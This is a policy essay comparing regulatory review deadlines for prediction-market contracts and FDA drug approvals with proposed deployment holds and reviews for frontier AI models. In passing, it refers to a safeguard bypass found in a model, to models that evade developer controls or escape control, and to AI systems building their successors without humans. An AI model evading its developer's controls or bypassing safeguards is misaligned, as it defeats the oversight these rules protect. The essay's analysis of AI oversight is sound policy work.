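Trading on prediction markets registered with the CFTC exceeded $25 billion in 2025. That September, two senators, Cortez Masto and Curtis (2025), wrote that the agency was "implicitly permitting" sports products that states and tribes regulate. In February 2026, the CFTC (2026) withdrew a 2024 proposal on event contracts and a staff advisory on sports contracts. Its new chairman, Michael Selig, called the 2024 proposal a frolic by the previous administration.

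The rule that the CFTC proposed in June 2026 would write default approval into the review itself. The agency would have to open a review within 10 days of a contract's listing. It would then follow a fixed schedule:

- By day 15, staff explain their concerns to the exchange.
- By day 30, the exchange responds and can offer to change the contract.
- By day 60, staff can make a recommendation to the commissioners.
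- By day 70, the exchange can reply to the recommendation.
- If the commissioners have issued no order when the 90 days and any agreed extension end, the contract stays listed.

This would give exchanges a fairer hearing than the current rule and give the commissioners better evidence when they vote. It would do little about short-lived contracts. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on January 5 for a game on February 9, and the CFTC opens its review on January 15. The exchange's first response would be due on February 14, five days after the game. The CFTC has since sent a final rule to the White House for review, Jarvis (2026) reported on November 23 in *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*.

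The CFTC has meanwhile begun to use its other power. In late October 2026, it stayed two sets of self-certified sports contracts on separate exchanges, according to the National Law Review's *Not So Fast* (2026). One set covered many kinds of basketball statistics, including some the CFTC thought easy to manipulate. The other covered rare final scores in football, and the agency questioned whether these contracts were swaps, a type of derivative it regulates. Delay hurt the exchanges in these cases, because they had to defend their certifications in writing while the contracts were off the market.

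On November 13, the CFTC also ordered Kalshi to halt contracts on what President Trump would say and opened a proceeding on whether Kalshi had falsely certified them, according to Engadget's *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches*. A White House teleprompter operator had reportedly made more than $100,000 from such bets. Kalshi complied with the order. In August, it had also removed contracts on what people would say at sports events, which had a monthly trading volume of $90 million, according to CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*.

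The CFTC can therefore stop contracts that people are already trading. But $25 billion a year is about $2 billion a month, so the contracts that Kalshi removed in August were a small part of the market. The agency would find it much harder to order the industry to give up ordinary sports contracts.

State governments have resisted more. By mid-November 2026, federal appeals courts had ruled for the states in three cases and for Kalshi in one, according to The Blaze's *Kalshi loses another circuit ruling* (2026). CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reported that the Ninth Circuit held in August that Kalshi's sports contracts were sports gambling, whatever Kalshi called them. Utah has brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders. The CFTC has sided with the companies and sued 12 states to defend its claim to be the only regulator of these markets, according to UA.News'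 *US court allows Maryland to apply gambling law to Kalshi platform*.

Crypto.com lost in Nevada and asked the Supreme Court to hear its case. Responses to that petition and two related ones were due on December 7, according to Protos' *Supreme Court to decide tax bill for prediction market operators*. Some companies have accepted limits in the meantime. Setty (2026) reported on December 2, in *Judge Bars Kalshi Sports Trades For New Yorkers Under 21*, that Kalshi agreed to keep New Yorkers under 21 out of its sports contracts while its New York case continues.

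The CFTC's first review probably became moot because the game was going to take place before the 90 days ended, not because the market had grown. Crypto.com's contracts were only three weeks old when the company refused to suspend them. The agency later changed its position more because of its new leadership than because of the market's size, although a growing industry may have found it easier to win support in Washington.

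Growth did make a ban more expensive. In its June proposal, the CFTC says the costs of banning a contract include what the exchange has already spent on compliance and the losses to traders who may have built strategies around the contract. Some of these costs exist only because the contract could trade before the review. European procurement law is stricter, since an authority that signs a contract illegally can't keep it in force by citing the cost of changing contractors.

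The larger legal question is not moot. The appeals courts have ruled against Kalshi despite its recent $40 billion valuation, and the Supreme Court could still allow states to shut down sports contracts. But people could not easily recover the money they have already lost, even after such a ruling.

### Who pays, and who controls the clock?

| Product | If the reviewer doesn't decide in time | Who bears the cost of a slow reviewer | What the company can do | What the reviewer can do |
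|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for sale, 1938–1962 | The drug can go on sale | Patients who take an unsafe drug | Press for a quick decision and supply doctors in the meantime | Call the application incomplete and restart the 60 days |
| Drugs for sale, since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | The company, and patients who need the drug | Gain little by waiting, so press the reviewer to decide | Ask for more data |
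| Human drug trials, now | The trial can begin | People in the trial | File a thin plan and hope that 30 days pass | Impose a clinical hold and keep it until satisfied |
| New chemicals, 1976–2016 | Production can begin | Workers and others exposed to the chemical | Supply little data and wait | Extend the review to 180 days |
| New chemicals, since 2016 | Production stays forbidden | The company, and customers who would benefit from the chemical | Suspend the review to add data and avoid restrictions | Ask the company to suspend the review, or miss the deadline |
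| Event contracts, now | The contract stays listed | Traders, and states that restrict gambling | List shortly before the event and refuse to suspend trading | Open a false-certification proceeding and stay the listing |

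## Do fixed deadlines make reviews worse?

A reviewer can always meet a deadline by ending the review early. The applicant then gets an answer by a known date, instead of waiting in a queue like the EPA's, but the reviewer may have to decide on limited evidence. The best data on this tradeoff come from the FDA, which accepted target dates for drug reviews in 1992. Later records show which of the drugs it approved turned out to have safety problems.

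### Fees in return for target dates

Under the 1962 drug law, the FDA faced no penalty for missing its 180-day deadline. By 1991 the average review took 33 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between Congress, the FDA and the drug industry. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA had to act on 90% of applications within 12 months or face funding cuts (Harvard News Office, 2008). Since the act's renewal in 1997, the target has been 10 months, or six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a disease much better than existing drugs do or treat one that has no satisfactory therapy. No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, but the renewal of its fees depends on whether it does.

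By 2001 the average review had fallen to 19 months. This was still longer than the target because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of faults, and a revised application then starts a new clock. It is hard to tell how much of the drop came from the deadlines, because the FDA's drug center also grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, partly with the new money.

### Approvals just before the date

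A March 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared new drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

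FDA staff said they couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, an agency official, also said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's data the share was only about 28%, so the two sides must have counted differently, perhaps because revised applications get new deadlines. If many of the comparison drugs had also faced a deadline, the study was not comparing rushed reviews with unhurried ones.

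Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs (about 13) had severe problems, against 5% of 226 others (about 11). The near-deadline rate was still higher, but it was now three times the other rate instead of almost five times. With so few drugs having severe problems, a handful of mistakes can change the result considerably.

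Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the comparison with 337 drugs and more statistical controls. The table shows how the odds of each problem for near-deadline drugs compared with the odds for other drugs. (The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

| Later problem | Odds ratio, original 2008 study | Odds ratio, 2011 study |
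|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Manufacturer drops a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

The estimates for withdrawal are imprecise because companies withdrew few drugs. The 2008 study's data were consistent with odds ratios from 1.3 to 27.8.

The FDA's economists disputed the second study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that it contained clear data errors and left out obvious explanations other than time pressure. When they corrected the data and added those factors, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. They knew the agency's records well, but the agency had a stake in the answer.

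Nicholas Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern among 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Brennan (2017) described their study in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. It counted 123 safety events after approval, and products approved near the deadline had them at 1.9 times the rate of other products. Only three of the events were withdrawals, and the rest were black-box warnings and safety notices, so the study mostly concerns risks that the FDA learned of or publicized late.

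### Did the deadlines cause the problems?

The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter and colleagues estimated the chance of approval in each month for drugs still under review. For priority drugs, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth, and it had dropped steeply by the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992, and when the target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, their peak moved too, which is strong evidence that the deadline had an effect.

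The link with safety is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned drugs to rushed and unrushed reviews at random. A drug still under review near the deadline may be there because its evidence is difficult or its benefits are close to its risks, and it might have had safety problems after a review of any length. In Downing's study, drugs with reviews shorter than 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. Speed alone can't explain the safety problems in that study, and the FDA probably finishes quickly when an application is straightforward.

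Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by matching near-deadline drugs to similar drugs that the FDA approved at other times. They also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the deadlines existed. This comparison helps because difficult drugs would presumably have taken longer then too. Both checks supported their result, but the matching couldn't account for reviewers' private doubts about a drug, which the data don't record.

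Some evidence suggests how a deadline could do harm. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors worried about a rush to finalize labels at the end of reviews. A label sets out the doses, the warnings and who shouldn't take the drug, so a hurried one can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. The FDA was also less likely to consult its outside advisory committees before approving a drug after the deadlines took effect.

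Reviewers can rush without a legal deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. They knew of no regulator that was formally judged on its output for the calendar year. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asian countries. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs didn't look more complex, and companies hadn't timed their applications to reach a December decision.

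Cohen and colleagues think that officials were rushing to finish pending drug reviews. They estimate very roughly that this causes between 1,400 and 9,000 extra deaths a year, but they can't measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, some haste could save lives on balance.

Based on these studies, deadline pressure probably lowers the quality of some reviews, but the size of the effect is uncertain. None of them shows that the FDA would do better without a deadline. The December rush would presumably continue, and patients would wait longer.

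### Ways to relieve the pressure

The FDA's first remedy was to hire more reviewers. By 2008, company fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent each year reviewing new drugs. The complaints in the 2003 survey came after a decade of hiring, so the extra staff did not remove the rush at the end of reviews, though the rush might have been worse without them.

The FDA can also refuse an incomplete application within 60 days of receiving it, which keeps reviewers from spending most of their time finding out what is missing. Since 2012, the 10-month clock for drugs with new active ingredients has started only after those 60 days. If a company submits major new data during the review, the agency can extend the target date by three months.

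An extension doesn't help much when the evidence is weak. The FDA took three extra months to review aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, and approved it on the new target date in June 2021. *Written Testimony of Reshma Ramachandran*, submitted to a congressional subcommittee, states that the FDA approved the drug despite the concerns of experts, including its own independent advisers. They wanted better evidence that the drug helped patients, and three months was far too short for a new trial.

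Aducanumab received accelerated approval, a form of conditional approval for drugs against serious diseases. The FDA accepts an indirect sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and the company must then run further studies to confirm that patients do better. This lets the FDA decide early while acknowledging that the evidence is incomplete, but it depends on the later studies and on the regulator's willingness to act on them.

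*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* describes two drugs that had disappointing trial results after approval. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 and revoked that approval in 2011, after a trial failed to show that it lengthened patients' lives. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Results from its confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that it didn't work, but it kept its approval until 2023.

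Most conditional drug approvals later become regular ones. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* covers 32 uses that the FDA approved conditionally from 2009 through 2018, and 19 had regular approval by the time of the study. The original trials had a median of 164 patients and the confirmatory trials had a median of 520, so waiting for the confirmatory trials would have delayed approval much longer.

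In a passage quoted by The People's Pharmacy, FDA staff reported that 88% of all the studies the agency required after approval, not just those for accelerated approvals, were on schedule in fiscal 2015. The rest were behind or had stopped. A study can be on schedule years before it has any results. The FDA acknowledged that it had never fined a company for failing to do a required study. Since the end of 2022, it has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, while the company still has a strong reason to cooperate.

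### Would the same happen with AI reviews?

A longer deadline helps an AI evaluator only if the evaluator lacks time. Suppose a review needs 80 days of expert work. Four testers would need 20 business days, so a 10-day limit would leave them half finished. Eight testers could meet the limit if the work can be split evenly. But if the developer takes eight days to supply a version of the model without safeguards, even the larger team has only two days for the tests that need it. A rule that pauses the deadline until that version arrives would make up for the delay in a way that adding staff can't.

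No published study seems to compare what the same evaluators found in the same AI model after a short period and after a long one. Charnock and colleagues expect longer access to reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, which would benefit developers too. AISI found that raising the computing limit changed the ability it measured, but testers could use more computing in the same week, so this doesn't show that more time helps. The Fable 5 case suggests that the choice of testers can matter as much as time, since Amazon's researchers needed only about two days to find their bypass. Evaluators could easily learn more by recording the day they made each serious finding. If most findings came in the last week, the evaluators probably needed longer.

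Review time may matter more for AI than for drugs. Drug reviewers mainly read evidence the company has already collected, often over five to ten years of human trials. AI testers produce much of their evidence during the review, so a shorter review leaves them with less evidence as well as less time to think about it.

The FDA's reviewers can also miss the date on one application in ten and still meet their target, and the drug stays off the market while they finish. Voluntary AI testers don't have that option, because the developer can release the model on launch day even if the testing isn't finished. These testers don't approve models, so a deadline can't make them rush an approval, but the developer may present their shallow results as reassurance.

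The FDA's 10-month deadline is too long for AI models. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after about two months, so a 10-month review would have ended long after most customers had switched. The FDA's fees would be easier to copy. CAISI's reported budget of $10 million a year is less than 2% of what the FDA was spending on new drug reviews in 2008, and developers could pay for more testers without getting to choose them. But if the fees had to be renewed every few years, as the FDA's do, the testers would have the same reason as the FDA to keep companies satisfied with their speed.

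Conditional approval could work for a hosted model. A regulator could allow its release after a short review, require further tests by a set date, and order its withdrawal if the developer did not complete them. The regulator would have to be more willing to act than the FDA was over Makena. Conditional approval would not work for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

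## What would a deployment hold for AI models have to specify?

To write a deployment hold into law, Congress would have to decide which models must wait, which kind of release the hold forbids, when the waiting period starts, and what happens if the reviewer is late. A careless answer to any of these could let a developer release a model early without breaking the law.

Several American proposals deal with at least some of these choices. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, combines public reports and outside audits with emergency orders. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Anthropic presented its own framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026 and was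 showing lawmakers a draft bill by October.

### Which models have to wait?

Most of these proposals start with the computing power that went into training. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but people often learn that only after training or even after release. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts. This is a good reason to use computing power in rules about training, but a weaker reason to use it in a hold on release, because by then the model exists and someone can test it. Executive Order 14409 already uses a test of hacking ability to decide which models it covers.

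According to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, the act would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could change that number by rule. Anthropic's June framework sets the threshold at 10^25. Belfield puts GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, so the lower threshold would cover models that are now years behind the best ones. Anthropic's framework applies only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. This exempts small companies, but it would also let a company below both figures publish the weights of a strong model without meeting any of the requirements.

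The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic wants officials to review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities, because training a dangerous model will probably take less and less computing power. A hold could use both computing-power and capability thresholds from the start. Developers would have to notify the reviewer of any training run above a certain size, and whether the finished model has to wait would depend on a short test.

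### Which act does the hold forbid?

A hold could begin at any of the four stages of deployment. If the hold covers internal use, it can reduce the risk that the model causes harm inside the company or is stolen, but outsiders will have trouble telling whether the developer is complying. If it covers partner access, it keeps the model from defenders and from companies like Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass in Fable 5. If it begins at public hosted access, both groups can work with the model during the review.

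Publishing a model's weights needs a separate rule. Suppose the law forbids "release" for 30 days, and a developer waits 30 days before opening a hosted model to the public. The developer could argue that the model has now been lawfully released, and publish the weights the next day. But the reviewer may have judged the hosted model acceptable only because of filters on the developer's servers, and those filters don't come with the weights. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating publication of the weights as a new release that needs its own review.

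Belfield describes a system that begins much earlier, in which regulators might eventually have to approve the largest training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and some risky biological experiments. Later they would also decide whether to authorize deployment. If the test results weren't good enough, they could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing.

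### When does the clock start, and who can stop it?

If the review period starts when the developer announces its plans, the developer can easily let most of it pass before handing over the model. If it starts only when the file is complete, a reviewer can delay the start by continuing to find gaps. Frances Kelsey used that power well against thalidomide, but a slow or hostile reviewer could use it to delay a harmless model for months.

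One compromise is to give the reviewer a few days to check the file. If the reviewer finds something missing, the review period pauses until the developer supplies it. Otherwise, the file counts as complete. The law would also have to list what belongs in the file. For an AI model, that should include the version to be released, a version with the safeguards removed, and the developer's own test results. Testers can do little serious work without both versions of the model.

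The EU's guidance of 20 business days is a reasonable starting point for the length of the hold. Some biological tests take longer, but most models won't need them. A short first stage could apply to every covered model and a longer second stage only to those with worrying results, as in merger review.

Someone must also be able to extend the hold, or reviewers who run out of time will have to either let the model be released before they finish or refuse it. But a reviewer that can extend the hold without limit could block a model without ever making a decision the developer could challenge. A law could allow one extension for stated reasons and require the developer's consent or a judge's order for any further extension.

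### What happens at the deadline, and who can block a release?

The law could set different defaults for different kinds of release when the reviewer misses its deadline. It could let the developer release a hosted model, because the developer can still repair or recall it if the reviewer later finds a problem. Open weights could stay private until the reviewer decides, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

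A reviewer that finishes on time must have the authority to act on its findings or give them to someone who does. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. A summary by PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, says provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days. Final orders would generally last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew them.

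The word "imminent" fits a model that is already causing harm better than one under review. Testers may find that a model can help someone design a biological weapon, but they can't know who will try it or when. If a developer publishes the weights in March and an attacker uses them in November, the danger was real in March but hard to call imminent. A standard for release could instead depend on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold, both of which testers can measure.

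The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a related gap in the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them, including loss of control of a model, count even if no harm occurs. Officials would therefore learn about many warning signs but could issue an emergency order only over a much larger danger.

### What about emergencies?

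During a serious cyberattack, defenders might need a model that is still on hold. The law could let the reviewer approve hosted access for named organizations, and the developer could end that access after the emergency. The developer shouldn't decide whether to approve access, because it gains from an early release, just as a US agency gains from overriding a stay on its own contract.

An emergency would rarely be a good reason to publish weights. Defenders can usually work with a hosted model, and publication would give attackers the weights too. A power company that can't send its data to outside servers might need the weights, but the developer could supply them privately under strict security.

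### How should a hold treat updates?

Developers may update a hosted model every few weeks. Exempting every update would give them an obvious way around the hold, but making each one wait 30 days would also delay safety fixes.

US medical device law offers a partial solution. Software that reads scans or monitors patients often improves when its maker retrains it on new data, but a significant change to a medical device normally needs a new review by the FDA. Since December 2022, the law has expressly allowed companies to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan do three things:

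- describe the changes the company expects to make
- explain how the company will develop and test each change, and what results the new version must achieve
- assess the benefits and risks of the changes

If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without another application. Suppose a company sells software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, as long as the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of cases. If the company later wants the software to check for tumors, it has to apply again.

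An AI developer's plan might similarly allow changes that make a model cheaper to run, and further training that keeps its scores on agreed hacking and biology tests within a set margin. Changes that only block more requests, such as the classifier Anthropic added to Fable 5, could take effect at once.

The comparison is seriously limited because stroke software has one job, which its maker can test thoroughly after each update. But training a general-purpose model to program better could also make it better at hacking, or at something none of the agreed tests cover, so the reviewer would need to run its own checks from time to time, preferably with tests the developer hasn't seen.

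The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report before deploying a new or "substantially modified" model, according to the legislative tracking service BillTrack50. A deployment hold with the same wording would have to define "substantially modified" by test results or by the amount of further training. Otherwise each developer would decide whether its own updates had to wait.

### What is the penalty for early release?

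The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would fine a developer at least $1 million for each day of a violation. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalties for defying an emergency order could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk, and people who willfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. If a deployment hold used these rates, a developer that released a hosted model 30 days early would owe at least $30 million at the first bill's rate and up to $300 million at the second's.

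Daily fines work well for hosted models, because the developer can stop the fine from growing by withdrawing the model, but they work badly for open weights. A developer might publish the weights on Monday, delete the page on Tuesday, and argue that the violation lasted one day. The copies would remain, so the release that does the most lasting damage could bring the smallest fine. A single large penalty would fit better. Anthropic's June framework proposes civil penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue that rise with repeated violations. However, Illumina closed its merger early, which shows that even a fine of 10% of turnover doesn't always deter.

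### Do any of the bills contain a standstill?

None of the four proposals in the table appears to contain a true standstill for public release.

| | FRONTIER Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations, from companies with high AI revenue or spending | The most powerful models |
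| Acts it could stop | Development, deployment and internal use | Release outside the developer's custody | Deployment | Release or use |
| Wait for a reviewer before release | None | None stated, but the developer must take part in federal testing | None in Anthropic's summary | None reported |
| Main time limits | Emergency orders of about 45 days, then up to 90, renewable | None for a single review | Serious incidents reported within 15 days | Imminent risks reported within 72 hours |
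| Who can block | Secretary of Commerce | The ban applies automatically to developers that don't take part | A government agency | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | Failure to take part in the testing program | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
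| Penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day | Tied to worldwide revenue | Not reported |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closest to a deployment hold. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing program and provide the material the department requests, which can include the model's weights. But a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently release its model while the tests were still running, because the ban depends on participation, not on the test results. The department might be able to delay release by requesting material that takes weeks to prepare, but that would be a clumsy way to create a waiting period.

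Under the FRONTIER Act, once a developer publishes its report, it can release the model the same day. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors, called independent verification organizations, to assess them continuously. If an auditor found something alarming before a launch, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order in time, but only with enough evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

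Anthropic's June framework is harder to classify. The Decoder reports that Amodei, in an accompanying essay, compared AI models with aircraft, which must pass technical inspections before they ship. A law that copied aircraft certification would be a strict hold. But in its summary of the framework, Anthropic asks for a power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments and says policymakers could start with a lighter approach, so the framework would also allow a system in which developers release first.

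A Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz can't be compared at this level of detail. In mid-September, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills announced but not yet introduced. In October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* described it only as a bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

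WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to suspend them or shut them down. That would make recalls of hosted models more dependable, but it wouldn't delay a release or let developers recall published weights.

Congress has had little time to act on any of this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought his package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December. Any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

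Trahan's office told Saxena that the FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in that form, states might no longer be able to require developers to wait for a review before releasing a model.

### Anthropic's October draft

The October draft would have independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia to suspend the model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill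 to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's report on the draft.

The 72-hour deadline applies to the evaluator and doesn't make the developer wait. Suppose an evaluator finishes on Monday and reports an imminent risk on Thursday. Commerce officials then need time to decide whether they agree, and the judge needs time to hear both sides. The reported terms don't forbid the developer from publishing the weights on Tuesday, and a suspension the following week would come too late. The evaluators also work on a periodic schedule, so they may not be examining the model when the developer launches it.

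Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading AI companies had done, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International reported two further objections, that the thresholds are high and that a company the law would regulate wrote it. Anthropic replied that the draft follows its June framework and called the policies "sensible". A spokesperson told Reuters that the draft would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments and would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and have them independently evaluated.

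Anthropic's reply is only partly convincing. The power to act proposed in the June framework covered a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which is easier to show than an imminent one. The framework also listed automated AI research as a fourth area of risk, which is missing from the reported terms of the October draft.

Business Today notes that the October draft mirrors language in California laws such as SB 53. SB 53 uses 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage to define the risks that a developer must assess and report, whereas the draft uses similar figures to limit when the government can stop a model. A high threshold does much more harm in the draft, because officials can't act on risks that fall below it.

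The requirement to go to a judge is easier to defend. The Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's warning, and experts still dispute whether the bypass was serious. Under the October draft, no federal agency could shut down a model on its own. If that limit also covers export controls, officials would have had to convince a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and they might well have failed. Requiring a judge is a good protection against hasty orders, but the draft would be safer if the developer had to keep the weights private while the judge considered the case.

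The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic opposed this unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that by November, Amodei wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

### A wait before a model helps to build its successors

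One of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay is "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He uses "full recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system building its own successor without human involvement. He says models can't do this yet but could in the near future.

Under Amodei's proposed speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to advance its next frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language account, adds that a qualified agency could extend the period and that safety work would be exempt.

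Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. According to Lotz, it will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on the capabilities of later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may later lengthen the wait. Diario TI says Amodei presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as experiments, so the company could also drop the wait.

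Both waits restrict internal use but not public release. In principle, a company could sell a new model to customers on the day it finished training, while its own researchers were still waiting to use it. Other parts of Amodei's plan could delay a release. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. They could also stop models above certain capability thresholds if safety hadn't improved to match, but Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds.

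*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much the wait would slow AI development, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Amodei had written in September about the value of gaining an extra year or two, which is much longer than either delay. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. This explanation is simple and probably right, though the exact figures depend heavily on a speculative forecasting model.

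The wait could still help outside reviewers, a benefit Gould and Bostock's estimate doesn't cover. Sixty days include more than 40 business days, about twice what the EU's guidance treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers who received the model on the first day could finish a serious review before the developer put it to one of its riskiest uses. Anthropic's 14 days include only ten business days, half what the guidance suggests.

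Such a wait would be hard to enforce. A researcher who uses the new model to find errors in training software may be doing both safety and capability work, so an exemption for safety work could become very wide. Evaluators inside the company might notice, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

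Some lawmakers consider waiting periods far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting his plan with Senator Bernie Sanders to permanently ban superintelligent AI.

### A 30-day hold, day by day

An invented case shows how the choices interact. A developer wants to open a hosted model to the public and publish its weights two weeks later. It gives the reviewer the model and a file on March 1, 2027, which counts as day 1 of a 30-day hold. If nothing interrupts the review, the hold ends on the night of March 30.

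On March 5, day 5 of the hold, the reviewer finds that the developer hasn't supplied a version of the model without safeguards, and the clock stops. The developer supplies it on March 9, which extends the hold by four days, to April 3.

On day 18, March 18, the developer submits an updated model. Further training has made it better at writing software, a change beyond those the reviewer agreed to in advance. Only 17 days of the hold remain. If the update did not extend the hold, a developer could submit a weak version first and the version it plans to release on day 29. If the update restarted the full 30 days, the hold would last until April 16, and developers would have a reason to delay improvements, including safety repairs. This law instead guarantees the reviewer at least 21 days with any significantly changed version, so the hold now ends on April 7.

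Day 30, March 30, passes without a decision. The reviewer is still on time then, but it later misses its deadline and finishes on April 20. It reports that a simple technique gets past the model's safeguards and that the model can then attack small company networks.

| | Silence permits release; interruptions ignored | Silence permits release; interruptions counted | Silence forbids release |
|---|---|---|---|
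| Hosted release possible from | March 31 | April 8 | The decision on April 20, if favorable |
| Days the reviewer had with the updated model by then | 13 | 21 | 33 |
| Weights due | April 14 | April 22 | Two weeks after any hosted release |
| Effect of the finding on April 20 | Six days too late for the weights | Two days before the weights are due | Before any release |

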